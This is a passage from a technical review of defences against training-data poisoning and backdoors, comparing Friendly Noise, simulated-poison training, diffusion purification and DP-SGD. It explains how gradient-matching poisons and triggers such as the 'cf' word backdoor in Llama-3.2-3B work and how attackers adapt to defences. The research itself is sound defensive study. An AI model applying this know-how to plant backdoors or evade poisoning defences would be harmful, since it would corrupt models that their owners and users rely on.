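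With four generated images for each real one, and 20% of the target class's training images poisoned, the attack succeeded 72% of the time on average and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Success ranged from 40% on a dataset with 196 types of car to 98% on a small subset of CIFAR-10. Xiang and colleagues told 20 people what triggers typically look like, then asked them to pick the poisoned image out of groups of five. They were wrong 80% of the time, the same rate as guessing. Purifying the training images with another diffusion model reduced the attack's success by only 16 to 21 percentage points on the three datasets tested.

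## Does adding noise or simulated poisons to training images work better?

Apart from MaxUp, the mixing and cutting methods gave limited protection against adaptive gradient matching. Researchers have also designed methods specifically to disrupt poisons, such as adding noise to every training image, simulating an attack during training, or passing each image through a generative model that redraws it.

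### Why optimised poisons are fragile

An attacker who uses gradient matching must alter a picture of a labrador until its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of an otter labelled "dog". The two gradients start far apart, and the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 16/255. If the gradient has to change by an amount $D$ while no pixel moves by more than $\xi$, it must change at an average rate of at least $D/\xi$. The attacker therefore has to find places where the gradient changes sharply in response to tiny changes in the image.

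Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, looked for such places by plotting the matching loss around training images:

$$m(\delta)=1-\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(x^t,y^{\text{adv}}),\ \nabla_\theta\mathcal L(x_i+\delta,y_i)\big).$$

The matching loss is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. Some images had regions of low matching loss within the attacker's limit and others had none, so only some images can become effective poisons. The ordinary training loss was also unusually high in those regions, so the network was less able to recognise the altered labrador as a dog.

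Liu and colleagues call these places sharp regions. A little extra noise moves a poisoned image out of one and spoils the match, while an ordinary image trains much as before. They also found that the network's output varied a great deal at random points close to the poisons. This doesn't prove that every poison is fragile. The gradient must change quickly somewhere between the original image and the poison, but the poison itself could be in a flatter region, and an attacker could search for one.

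### Friendly Noise

Noise that is strong enough to disturb poisons can also make ordinary images harder to learn. Liu and colleagues therefore put much of it where it does little harm. The network first trains for five passes through the data with random noise only. The program then looks for the largest change to each image that leaves the network's prediction roughly the same:

$$\epsilon_i=\arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\zeta}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\epsilon)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i)\big)-\lambda\|\epsilon\|_2 .$$

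The first term measures how much the predicted class probabilities change. The second rewards larger noise, $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and $\zeta$ limits the change to any one pixel value. The program solves this once per image and keeps the resulting "friendly" noise for the rest of training. It has to do this after some training, because an untrained network can't be used to tell which changes are harmless, but before the attack succeeds.

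Friendly noise is concentrated in parts of the image that the network recognises robustly, and barely changes the rest. A poison's perturbation could survive there, so the defence also adds fresh random noise $\mu_i$ at every training step and trains on $x_i+\epsilon_i+\mu_i$. This random noise can be Bernoulli, which moves each pixel value up or down by a fixed amount, uniform, which takes any value between those two limits, or Gaussian, which follows a bell curve. The table gives the results for friendly noise combined with Bernoulli noise, each limited to 16/255.

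| Attack | What the victim trains | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, 8/255 | whole network, from scratch | 50% → 0% | 93.6% → 91.6% |
| Gradient matching, 16/255 | whole network, from scratch | 75% → 0% | 93.5% → 91.5% |
| Sleeper Agent | whole network, from scratch | 83% → 22% | 91.6% → 89.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | last layer only | 100% → 35% | 92.1% → 79.4% |
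| Feature collision | last layer only | 100% → 30% | 92.1% → 79.1% |

The defence works well against gradient matching and lowers accuracy by two points. In transfer learning it is much weaker and lowers accuracy by 13 points, probably because the frozen layers can't adapt to noisy images. Liu and colleagues' description of the accuracy loss as slight fits only their tests of training from scratch.

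Two other groups re-ran the defence. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (2024), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin found that gradient matching succeeded 8% of the time and Sleeper Agent 14%, with clean accuracy about five points lower than without a defence. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 10% of the time, and accuracy fell by only about three points, so the large accuracy loss in transfer learning may depend on the set-up. In *PureGen* (2024), Bhat, Jiang and colleagues tried 100 sets of gradient matching poisons instead of the usual 20, and none succeeded against the Gaussian version.

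Narcissus is a clean-label backdoor attack whose trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, optimised to push a network's prediction strongly towards one class. Friendly Noise reduced the attack's average success rate over ten target classes from 44% to 8%, but the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time for the worst class.

### What does the optimised noise add?

Liu and colleagues also tested each component separately against gradient matching at 16/255. To keep the total comparable, they doubled the limit to 32/255 when using one component alone. The table gives attack success over 20 trials, with clean accuracy in brackets.

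| Random noise | Random noise alone | With friendly noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0% (89.5%) | 0% (91.5%) |
| Bernoulli | 5% (89.3%) | 0% (91.5%) |
| Uniform | 0% (91.6%) | 5% (91.9%) |

Friendly noise alone left attack success at 10%, with 91.7% accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that friendly and random noise need to be combined because random noise alone lowers accuracy too much. They cite the Gaussian and Bernoulli results, but uniform noise alone did as well as the best versions of the full method and needed no optimisation.

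The three kinds of noise weren't equally strong. Bernoulli noise with a limit of 32/255 moves every pixel value by the full 32, while uniform noise with the same limit moves it by 16 on average. The two points of accuracy that friendly noise seems to preserve may therefore come only from halving the Bernoulli noise. A test of Bernoulli noise of 16/255 alone would have shown whether this is the case, but the comparison doesn't include one.

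The optimised part could still matter against other attacks. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping and colleagues found that 90% of Bullseye Polytope attacks still succeeded against Bernoulli noise of 16/255 alone when only the last layer was trained. With Friendly Noise, 35% succeeded in a similar test, but the total noise was twice as large and the loss of accuracy much greater. Nobody has reported a noise-only result for Sleeper Agent. For gradient matching, the evidence supports adding noise but gives little reason to optimise it.

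### Can the attacker allow for the noise?

Liu and colleagues argue that no attacker could practically adapt to the random part of the defence, because there would be too many combinations of noise to account for. With Bernoulli noise, an image with $p$ pixels has $2^p$ possible patterns, and the pattern changes at every training step.

An attacker doesn't need to go through them, though. It is enough to make the poison work on average,

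$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\xi}\ \mathbb E_{\mu}\big[m(\delta+\mu)\big],$$

and a few random patterns at each step of the optimisation give a usable estimate of that average. Ordinary training does the same when it estimates the loss over 50,000 images from batches of 128. Researchers who study attacks on inputs at test time call this expectation over transformation, and Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, used it to evaluate their own randomised defence. Random crops and flips also come in many combinations, yet gradient matching overcame them once the attacker sampled them while making the poisons.

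Liu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack by adding randomly sampled Bernoulli noise to the procedure that makes Sleeper Agent poisons. Success against the defended network rose from 22% to 31%, and adding friendly noise from earlier runs as well gave about the same result. Because the figures lie within one standard deviation of each other, they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot succeed. But each figure has an error of eight or nine percentage points, so the test can't show whether the adaptation is ineffective or raises success by nearly half. Liu and colleagues didn't report an adaptive version of gradient matching, the attack against which the defence looks strongest. Hong and colleagues list adaptive attacks on Friendly Noise as future work.

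The size of the noise may hinder attackers more than the number of patterns. Geiping and colleagues tried a similar adaptation against adversarial training, in which the defender adds to each training image the small change that most increases the loss. Attackers who included such changes while making their poisons could overcome the defence, but only if the defender's changes were smaller than their own. In Friendly Noise, the two components together can change a pixel value by up to 32/255, twice the attacker's limit.

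### Training on simulated poisons

Geiping and colleagues' defence, adversarial poisoning, adapts adversarial training to data poisoning. The defender attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify images correctly despite the attacks.

The program randomly splits each batch of 128 images. At the usual setting of 75%, about 96 images become simulated poisons and the other 32 become targets. It temporarily gives all the targets one wrong label, the most common label among the poisons. It then runs gradient matching to alter the poisons until their average gradient resembles that of the mislabelled targets. Finally, the network trains on the whole batch with the correct labels:

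$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal L(x_p+\delta^*,y_p,\theta)+\mathcal L(x_t,y_t^{\text{true}},\theta),\qquad \delta^*\approx\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}m(\delta).$$

Here $x_p$ are the poisons, $x_t$ the targets and $\delta^*$ the simulated perturbations. The defender uses only five optimisation steps, compared with about 250 for a real attack, because the defender has the actual network in its current state, while the attacker has to use a stand-in network.

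Learning the altered poisons would normally move the targets towards the wrong class. In this defence the network must also classify the targets correctly, so it learns features that don't link the poisons to the targets. Geiping and colleagues plotted the features of real poisons and found that they no longer gathered around the target in the defended network. When a few poisons did come close to the target, the network assigned them to the target's class despite their labels, as if they were mislabelled pictures.

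In these tests, the defence simulated either the attack in use or gradient matching regardless of the attack. The table gives attack success, mostly over 20 trials with a bound of 16/255.

| Attack | What the victim trains | No defence | Same attack simulated | Gradient matching simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison (8/255) | whole network, from scratch | 70% | 10% | 10% |
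| Bullseye Polytope | all layers, fine-tuned | 80% | 0% | 8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | last layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Feature collision | last layer only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | last layer only | 56% | 25% | 3% |

The last column matters most in practice, because a defender doesn't know which attack to expect. Simulating gradient matching protected against all of these attacks, often better than simulating the attack actually used. Convex Polytope was harder to stop. In a separate test, set up so that the attack would work, its success rate fell only from 90% to 40%.

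The defence needs many simulated poisons. When the victim trained only the last layer, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 90% of the time with simulated poisons making up a quarter of each batch, and 70% of the time with half. At three quarters, success fell to 10%, and clean accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 92.0% without the defence. Some of the protection remains when the network is reused. When the victim took a network trained this way and retrained its last layer without any defence, the attack succeeded 20% of the time.

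Most of these tests were adaptive, meaning that the attacker made the poisons on a network trained with the same defence and settings. In transfer learning, the attacker also had the victim's exact pretrained network. MetaPoison was an exception because its poisons were ready-made. The 0% for gradient matching is therefore stronger evidence than the same figure for Friendly Noise. The defence tested here also stopped more adaptive attacks than MaxUp and reduced accuracy less.

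Geiping and colleagues tried a further adaptation, in which the attacker simulated the defence while optimising the poisons. This weakened the attack because the gradients became too erratic to follow. The result shows that this way of searching for poisons fails, but a better search might still find poisons that get past the defence.

With this method, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took four hours and 14 minutes instead of 16 minutes, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%. Liu and colleagues re-ran the method with twice as many passes through the data. Accuracy fell less, from 93.5% to 91.3%, and no attacks succeeded. Friendly Noise achieved nearly the same result in 37 minutes, while this method took four and a half hours.

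Simulating poisons worked less well against patch backdoors. Geiping and colleagues pasted random noisy patches onto training images, which reduced the success of a noisy checkerboard trigger from 70% to 30%, but that of a Firefox logo only from 80% to 66%. Optimising the patches to be as harmful as possible took six hours and hardly helped against either trigger. Pasting in pieces of other training images, as in CutMix, worked better, especially against the logo.

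They regard several ordinary augmentations as special cases of their method. For example, pasting a uniform grey patch is the same as cutout, and laying a faint copy of one image over another is a form of mixup. This helps explain why those augmentations work against some attacks but not others, because each simulates a particular kind of poison and real poisons may be different.

### Redrawing the training images

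A defender can also add noise to the training images and then remove it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. The noise overwhelms the poison's perturbation, and the diffusion model fills in plausible detail. The victim then trains as usual on the resulting images.

Hong and colleagues did this with a publicly available diffusion model. When the victim adapted an existing network, a small amount of noise reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to 0%, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. When the victim trained from scratch, the same amount of noise reduced gradient matching's success rate from 65% to 9%, but accuracy fell from 92.3% to 86.5%. More noise reduced the success rate to 3% and accuracy to 72%.

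The results also depended on how the poisons were limited. When the limit applied to the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, gradient matching still succeeded 54% of the time against the small amount of noise, and Sleeper Agent's success rate rose from about 41% to 67%. The paper's abstract reports attack success of 0–16% and a negligible loss of accuracy, but its tests on models trained from scratch don't achieve both at once.

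PureGen uses generative models trained specifically for this purpose. One is an energy-based model, which gives each image a score $G(x)$, called its energy, that is low for natural-looking images. Poisoned images tended to have higher energy than clean ones. The defence moves each image downhill in small, slightly random steps:

$$x_{\tau+\Delta\tau}=x_\tau-\Delta\tau\,\nabla_x G(x_\tau)+\sqrt{2\Delta\tau}\,\varepsilon_\tau,$$

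where $\Delta\tau$ is the step size and $\varepsilon_\tau$ is random noise. After about 150 steps, a poisoned image was closer to its original than to the version the attacker had made. More steps gradually erase useful detail. The other version uses a diffusion model that has learned to remove only moderate noise, which gave better protection than training it to generate whole images from nothing.

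Bhat and colleagues compared both with JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Treatment of training images | Gradient matching | Narcissus, average of ten classes | Narcissus, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% (94.8%) | 44% (94.9%) | 94% |
| JPEG compression, setting 75 | 2% (92.7%) | 1.8% (92.9%) | 4.1% |
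| Energy-based model | 1% (93.0%) | 1.4% (92.9%) | 2.5% |
| Diffusion model | 0% (90.9%) | 1.6% (91.0%) | 2.8% |

JPEG compression, which any computer can do almost instantly, performed about as well as the energy-based model. As with uniform noise, a simple method gave most of the benefit, which suggests that these poisons are easy to disturb. Hong and colleagues similarly argue from their own results that current attacks don't make full use of the perturbation they are allowed.

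The generative models were more useful in harder tests. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes, Narcissus succeeded 62% of the time without a defence and 19% after JPEG compression, but its success rate on the worst class was still 92%. The diffusion model reduced the average success rate to 5% and the rate for the worst class to 8%. None of the methods stopped the strongest attack tested, in which Narcissus altered every image of a class by up to 16/255. That attack succeeded 99% of the time without a defence, 69% after diffusion, and 54% after the best combination of the two models.

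Cleaning CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes with the energy-based model and 70 minutes with diffusion. Training one classifier on the same hardware took about an hour. The cleaning times don't include training the generative models, but each dataset needs to be cleaned only once. Both methods still worked when the generative models' own training data contained Narcissus poisons, except that the energy-based model did poorly at 16/255.

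Bhat and colleagues also gave the Narcissus attacker the energy-based model. The most successful adaptation raised the poisons' success against an undefended network from 31% to 47% on the three classes tested, but only 1.3% of attacks got past the energy-based defence. In the most thorough adaptation, the attacker used the model at every stage, and the poisons barely worked even without a defence. As with adversarial poisoning, that failure reflects the limits of the attacker's search more than the limits of the best possible poison.

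A successor, *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025), replaces the hundreds of small steps with one pass through a network. An encoder turns a CIFAR-10 image into an 8×8 grid of vectors. The program replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 learned ones, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Because there are so few learned vectors, this replacement removes most faint perturbations. Gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope never succeeded, and Narcissus succeeded 1.6% of the time, with 94.6% clean accuracy. Branch and colleagues report that the method is more than 50 times faster than the step-by-step methods.

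They describe the rounding as a bottleneck that attackers cannot bypass, but they report no adaptive attack. Their procedure also cleans test images before classifying them. That could remove the Narcissus trigger, so the attack's low success rate may not come entirely from cleaner training data.

*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) instead cleans only the inputs, leaving the training data and the backdoored model unchanged. It blurs each input image to damage any trigger, then restores the image with a generator guided by a description of its content. This may help someone who has to use a model they didn't train. It isn't designed for targeted poisoning, where the input has no trigger to remove.

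Attackers can also use generative models. *DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2024) redraws images with a diffusion model, looks for those whose predicted label changes as they are redrawn, and corrects their labels. The paper reports that this mitigated nine common backdoors with little loss of accuracy. But when Xiang and colleagues tested DataElixir against their backdoors in generated images, the backdoors mostly survived. This is probably because a diffusion model had already made the triggers look like natural image detail, which another diffusion model would tend to keep.

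## Does clipping and adding noise to gradients stop poisoned examples?

The defences above change the training images. Since a poison can affect the model only through its gradient, a defender can instead leave the images alone and limit how far any one of them moves the parameters. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) proposed this approach, which they called gradient shaping, in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. Most earlier defences tried to find and remove poisons, which required some idea of what poisons look like, whereas gradient shaping treats every training example alike.

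### How poisoned gradients differ from clean ones

The idea is based on the observation that the gradients of poisons tend to be longer than those of clean examples and to point in a different direction. Hong and colleagues measured both differences on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes.

The researchers first tested poisons that contradict the clean data. They laid a picture of a coat over a picture of a dress, at various strengths, and kept the label "dress". They added 100 of these pictures to 10,800 clean ones and trained a simple linear classifier from scratch. They also used them to retrain a small neural network that had already learned the whole dataset. In both cases the poisons had longer gradients than the clean images. The cosine of the angle between the poison and clean gradients was negative, so learning the poisons partly undid what the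 model learned from clean images. The gap in length was wider in retraining because the network had little left to learn from the clean images, so their gradients were short.

The results were different for inserted patches. Hong and colleagues put a white square on 1% of the training images, labelled them all "coat", and retrained the network for 20 passes through the data. The patched images had much longer gradients at first, but the difference faded, and by the end the ratio of the lengths and the cosine were both close to zero. Once the network has learned that a white square means "coat", it makes few mistakes on patched images, so they produce only short gradients. The cosine near zero is consistent with a backdoored network remaining accurate on ordinary inputs, because learning the patch hardly conflicts with learning anything else.

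This suggests that limiting gradient length may not work well against backdoors. The limit affects the patched images only while the network is still learning the patch. It can slow that learning, but if many images carry the patch, the network may just take longer to learn it. Hong and colleagues didn't test their defence against patches, so the evidence comes from later work.

### How DP-SGD works

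To put gradient shaping into practice, Hong and colleagues used an existing algorithm. Abadi and colleagues had designed DP-SGD in 2016 for differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example. For a batch of $B$ examples with per-sample gradients $g_i$, each step updates the parameters as follows:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \|g_i\|_2/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

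Here $\eta$ is the step size. The fraction shortens any gradient longer than the clipping norm $C$ to length $C$ and leaves shorter ones unchanged. The last term adds Gaussian noise to every parameter, and the noise multiplier $\sigma$ sets its strength relative to $C$.

Suppose a batch contains 99 clean images with gradients of length 1 and one poisoned image with a gradient of length 10, all pointing the same way so that their lengths add up. The poisoned image contributes about 9% of the update. Clipping every gradient to length 1 reduces its share to 1%. If the batch contains ten such poisoned images and 90 clean ones, clipping reduces the poisoned images' combined share from 53% to 10%. An attacker can therefore make up for clipping by adding more poisoned images.

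Clipping changes only a gradient's length, so it can't correct the difference in direction. The noise is meant to help with that. With $\sigma=1$, the noise in any one direction is typically as large as a single example's maximum contribution, so it hides the effect of one poisoned example. If the gradients of all 100 examples point the same way, their sum is up to 100 times as large as the noise, and the network still learns from them. DP-SGD therefore preserves patterns that many examples share and suppresses those that occur in only a few.

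That explains much of the loss in accuracy, because ordinary data also contains rare patterns that the network needs to learn. The noise also affects every parameter. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so with $\sigma=1$ the noise vector is about 3,300 times as long as one clipped gradient. The sum of a batch of 100 clipped gradients is at most 100 times as long as one. Much of the noise cancels out over many steps, but enough remains to reduce accuracy.

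Hong and colleagues chose $C$ and $\sigma$ only to weaken the attacks, which let them use much less noise than a meaningful privacy guarantee would require.

### One poison and many poisons

They tested the defence against feature collision, with an attacker who fully knew the network. The victim first trained a model on clean data for 100 passes, then retrained it for 50 passes on the same data with poisons added. For each of 100 targets, the attacker had up to 100 candidate poisons and succeeded if any one of them, used alone, caused the intended misclassification.

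The table shows the results for a single poison. Purchase-100 is a set of shopping records in 100 classes. "Accuracy lost" is relative, so a model that falls from 60% accuracy to 30% has lost 50%.

| Model and data | Success, no defence | Success, clipping only | Accuracy lost | Success, clipping and noise | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Purchase-100 | 47% | 9% ($C=0.1$) | under 10% | 9% ($C=4$, $\sigma=0.01$) | under 10% |
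| Small fully connected network, FashionMNIST | not stated | 1% ($C=1$) | 4% | 0% ($C=2$, $\sigma=0.8$) | under 10% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 21% ($C=0.1$) | 48% | 21% ($\sigma=0.4$) | 15% |

Clipping alone stopped most attacks on the two simpler tasks. On CIFAR-10, it cut the model's accuracy by nearly half, and one in five attacks still succeeded. The model regained some of that accuracy in the second CIFAR-10 result, which added noise. Noise can't raise accuracy by itself, so that result presumably used looser clipping.

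DP-SGD brought the lengths of poisoned and clean gradients closer together, as intended. In one attack on Purchase-100, the poison's gradient was on average 7.5 times as long as a clean gradient under ordinary training, and the attack succeeded. With DP-SGD, it was 1.1 times as long, and the attack failed.

An attacker who could use several poisons at once was much harder to stop. Against logistic regression on Purchase-100, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping norm tested. Tighter clipping raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.1 to 5.4 and lowered the model's accuracy by about 1%. Heavy noise reduced the attack's success rate to 7% for logistic regression and 0% for a small neural network, but the models lost 75% and 61% of their accuracy, which would make them useless.

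Hong and colleagues blame this loss on the fixed amount of noise. Clean gradients shrink as the model learns, but the noise does not, so it increasingly obscures them. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous pass. This would give up the privacy guarantee, and they left the idea for future work.

They also tried DP-SGD in only one of the two stages, again with logistic regression. With DP-SGD in retraining alone, a single poison succeeded 18% of the time, and several poisons together succeeded 62% of the time. With DP-SGD in the first stage alone, a single poison succeeded 17% of the time, even though the victim then retrained without any defence. Several poisons together always succeeded in that case, but the attacker needed 3.5 on average instead of 1.8. A public model trained with DP-SGD could therefore give some protection to people who adapt it later.

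Clipping reduced the damage from randomly flipped labels by more than half, but it failed against a stronger indiscriminate attack, which aims to lower a model's accuracy in general. That attack used 4,320 poisons, of which 3,970 were copies of a single picture of a coat. Limiting each copy's gradient does little when there are thousands of copies. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic, and a defender who looked for duplicates would notice it.

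### Noise against gradient matching

Gradient matching is a harder test because it spreads its effect over hundreds of poisoned examples. Borgnia and colleagues tested DP-SGD against it under the same conditions as mixup and CutMix.

| Gradient noise | Success, ordinary attack | Success, adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
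| 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

Light noise hardly protected the model. Heavier noise almost completely stopped the ordinary attack but not the adaptive one, and it more than doubled the network's errors on clean images.

Geiping and colleagues adapted the attack by applying the victim's clipping and noise to the poisons' gradient while optimising the poisons. They drew new noise each time they calculated the matching loss. As with noise added to images, the poisons only need to work on average over the noise. They call their method naive, so a more careful attacker might do better.

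They also report that keeping the attack's success rate below 15% lowered clean accuracy by more than 20 points. That seems to conflict with the table, where success fell to 1% with a loss of about ten points. The two results are compatible if the larger loss refers to the adaptive attack, which would need more noise than the table's heavier setting.

Both groups used a modified form of DP-SGD that clipped the average gradient of each batch to a length of 1, instead of clipping each example's gradient separately. Borgnia and colleagues explain in their extended paper that they had to do this because ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation. This rescales each image's features using the average and spread of the whole batch, so each image's output depends on all the others and the gradient can't be neatly divided into one part per image.

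The change removes the main protection that clipping offers. In the example with one long poison gradient, the average gradient has a length of 1.09. Clipping it to 1 shrinks the poisoned and clean contributions by the same 8%, so the poison still supplies about 9% of the update. These experiments therefore tested the effect of noise, which caused most of the accuracy loss.

Clipping each example's gradient might have given a better result. Liu and colleagues found that gradient matching poisons tend to have a high training loss, which often comes with large gradients. But the attack depends on the direction of the gradients, which clipping preserves, and 500 poisons can each contribute a little.

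Geiping and colleagues varied only the noise because they understood Hong and colleagues to have found that DP-SGD works because of its noise. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, cite the same paper as evidence that the benefit comes from clipping alone. Hong and colleagues' experiments partly support both views, since clipping was often enough against one poison, but several poisons required noise.

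The extended paper by Borgnia and colleagues also compares DP-SGD with mixup in a way that may be unfair. It lists attack success of 86% for DP-SGD with light noise and 5% for four-way mixup. The 86% matches the adaptive result in the table above, but the 5% is for an attacker who didn't know about the defence. Against an adaptive attacker, the figure for four-way mixup is 55%, which is still better than DP-SGD with light noise, but by a much smaller margin.

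### Patch backdoors

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, tested standard DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient, against backdoors triggered by a patch. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet as a feature extractor, so DP-SGD trained only two new layers on CIFAR-10. The attacker put a 4×4 patch on some images of one class and labelled them as another. Razmi et al. left out data augmentation, which would have weakened the attack by itself.

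Without a defence, clean accuracy was 91.2%, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time when half the class had the patch. When 10% of the class had it (500 images, or 1% of the dataset), DP-SGD with a privacy budget of $\varepsilon=2$ held attack success to 1% or less, with 88.7% clean accuracy. The budget limits how much the trained model can depend on any one example, and a smaller budget requires more noise. At $\varepsilon=1$, the attack succeeded more often as the number of patched images grew.

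How much accuracy the defender lost for a given reduction in attack success depended heavily on the type of optimiser, the learning rate and the clipping norm. Tighter clipping did not reliably help. Razmi and colleagues suspect that with tight clipping, heavy noise and a low learning rate, the network can barely learn what ordinary images look like but still learns the trigger, which is striking and the same in every poisoned image. A defender who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to choose the right settings. Razmi and colleagues think differences in settings explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether DP-SGD works.

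Privacy may also contribute less to the protection than the algorithm's name suggests. Razmi and colleagues tested PATE, another private training method, in which 200 networks train on separate parts of the data and then vote on labels for a final network. When half the class had the patch, PATE with its privacy noise switched off gave the best results of all the methods. The protection came from splitting the poisoned images among the networks and discarding images on which the networks disagreed. Jagielski and Oprea had already argued in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (2021) that differential privacy is not itself a defence, and that much of its apparent success comes from robust learning algorithms.

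ALIBI, a method that adds noise to the training labels instead of the gradients, also held the attack on 10% of the class to 1% or less. Its clean accuracy, 89.5%, was slightly higher than DP-SGD's, and training took 59 seconds instead of 140. It would probably work less well against clean-label attacks, where the poisons' labels are already correct.

### Has the accuracy cost shrunk?

Researchers have recently reported smaller losses, at least when the victim adapts a large pretrained model. Waheed and colleagues used DP-SGD to train Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They ran the experiment with Amulet, their software library for testing how a defence against one risk affects others. They froze the model and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The attacker inserted the meaningless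 word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training sentences and gave them a false label. The table shows attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Poisoned sentences | No defence | DP-SGD, $\varepsilon=8$ | DP-SGD, $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 (0.1%) | 98.9% (95.9%) | 3.6% (94.2%) | 2.0% (90.1%) |
| 673 (1%) | 99.95% (96.2%) | 54.7% (94.1%) | 50.2% (89.5%) |
| 3,367 (5%) | 100% (95.9%) | 97.3% (93.8%) | 98.6% (88.1%) |

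With the looser privacy budget, DP-SGD lowered accuracy by only about two points and stopped nearly all attacks that used 67 poisons, but it had almost no effect on attacks that used 3,367. Waheed and colleagues explain that a few dozen poisons are outliers, which clipping and noise suppress, whereas thousands form a group whose gradients point the same way. The stricter budget lowered accuracy by about four to six more points and made little difference to the attacks, because the looser one already stopped the smallest attack and neither stopped the largest.

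They warn that testing only one of these poison counts would have given a misleading picture of the defence. The percentage of poisoned data is also a poor predictor of how well the defence works. DP-SGD almost completely stopped the patch attack on 1% of CIFAR-10, but about half of the triggered sentences still worked when the attacker had poisoned 1% of the film reviews.

Accuracy therefore fell by two to three points in these two studies, compared with about ten in the older test against gradient matching. Most of the difference probably comes from pretraining. A pretrained model already has useful features, so it needs to learn less from noisy gradients. The victim also trains fewer parameters. The two new layers in the experiment by Razmi and colleagues have about half a million, compared with 11 million in a ResNet-18, so the noise vector is four to five times shorter at the same settings.

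These results don't show that DP-SGD now has smaller drawbacks for a network trained from scratch. Both studies used patches or words with false labels, and neither tested gradient matching or an attacker who adapted to the defence. Attackers can design poisons with DP-SGD in mind. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea created new poisoning attacks to measure how much privacy DP-SGD provides in practice. Their method works only if the poisons measurably affect the trained model.

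A better mathematical analysis can also give DP-SGD stronger robustness guarantees without changing the training. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) proves higher accuracy under attack for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits than earlier analyses could. A given amount of noise still lowers accuracy as much as before.

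*Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) studies backdoor attacks on federated learning systems protected by differential privacy. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model and send in parameter updates instead of data. The paper cites earlier experiments in which differential privacy made such systems more resistant to backdoors with an acceptable loss of accuracy. The attacker in this study controls some of the participants and can manipulate the updates they send, whereas someone who can only alter training images can influence the model only through the gradients the victim calculates from them.

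## Which of these defences come with a mathematical guarantee?

DP-SGD has a mathematical guarantee, and so does mixup when the defender adds random noise. Other methods get a guarantee by training many models and taking a majority vote, or by calculating limits on every model that poisoned training could produce. Mixup alone, CutMix, Friendly Noise and adversarial poisoning have none. A guarantee covers every attack within stated limits, including attacks not yet invented. The results above come only from attacks that researchers could run at the time, and a better attack might do more damage. In most cases, though, the guarantee covers far fewer or far weaker poisons than those attacks use.

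### Why privacy limits poisoning

Differential privacy applies to training methods that involve chance, such as the noise in DP-SGD. Let $M(D)$ be the model that results from training on dataset $D$. The method is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$P[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

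Let $S$ be the set of all models that classify the otter as a dog, and let $\delta=0$. Changing one training example can then multiply the probability of that mistake by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, whatever the attacker changes it to. Changing $l$ examples can multiply it by at most $e^{l\varepsilon}$. A positive $\delta$ adds a small probability to these limits.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a general bound. The attacker has a cost, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. Let $J(D)$ be the expected cost after training on clean data and $J(\tilde D)$ the expected cost after the attacker has changed $l$ examples. If the cost is never negative and $\delta=0$,

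$$J(\tilde D)\ \ge\ e^{-l\varepsilon}J(D).$$

The proof uses the fact that the expected value of a non-negative cost is the area under the curve that gives, for each amount $a$, the probability that the cost exceeds $a$. Changing one example can't reduce any of these probabilities below $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times its original value, so the area can't shrink below that fraction either. Repeating the argument for each of $l$ changed examples gives the bound. It holds even if the attacker knows all the training data and the method, as long as the random noise remains secret.

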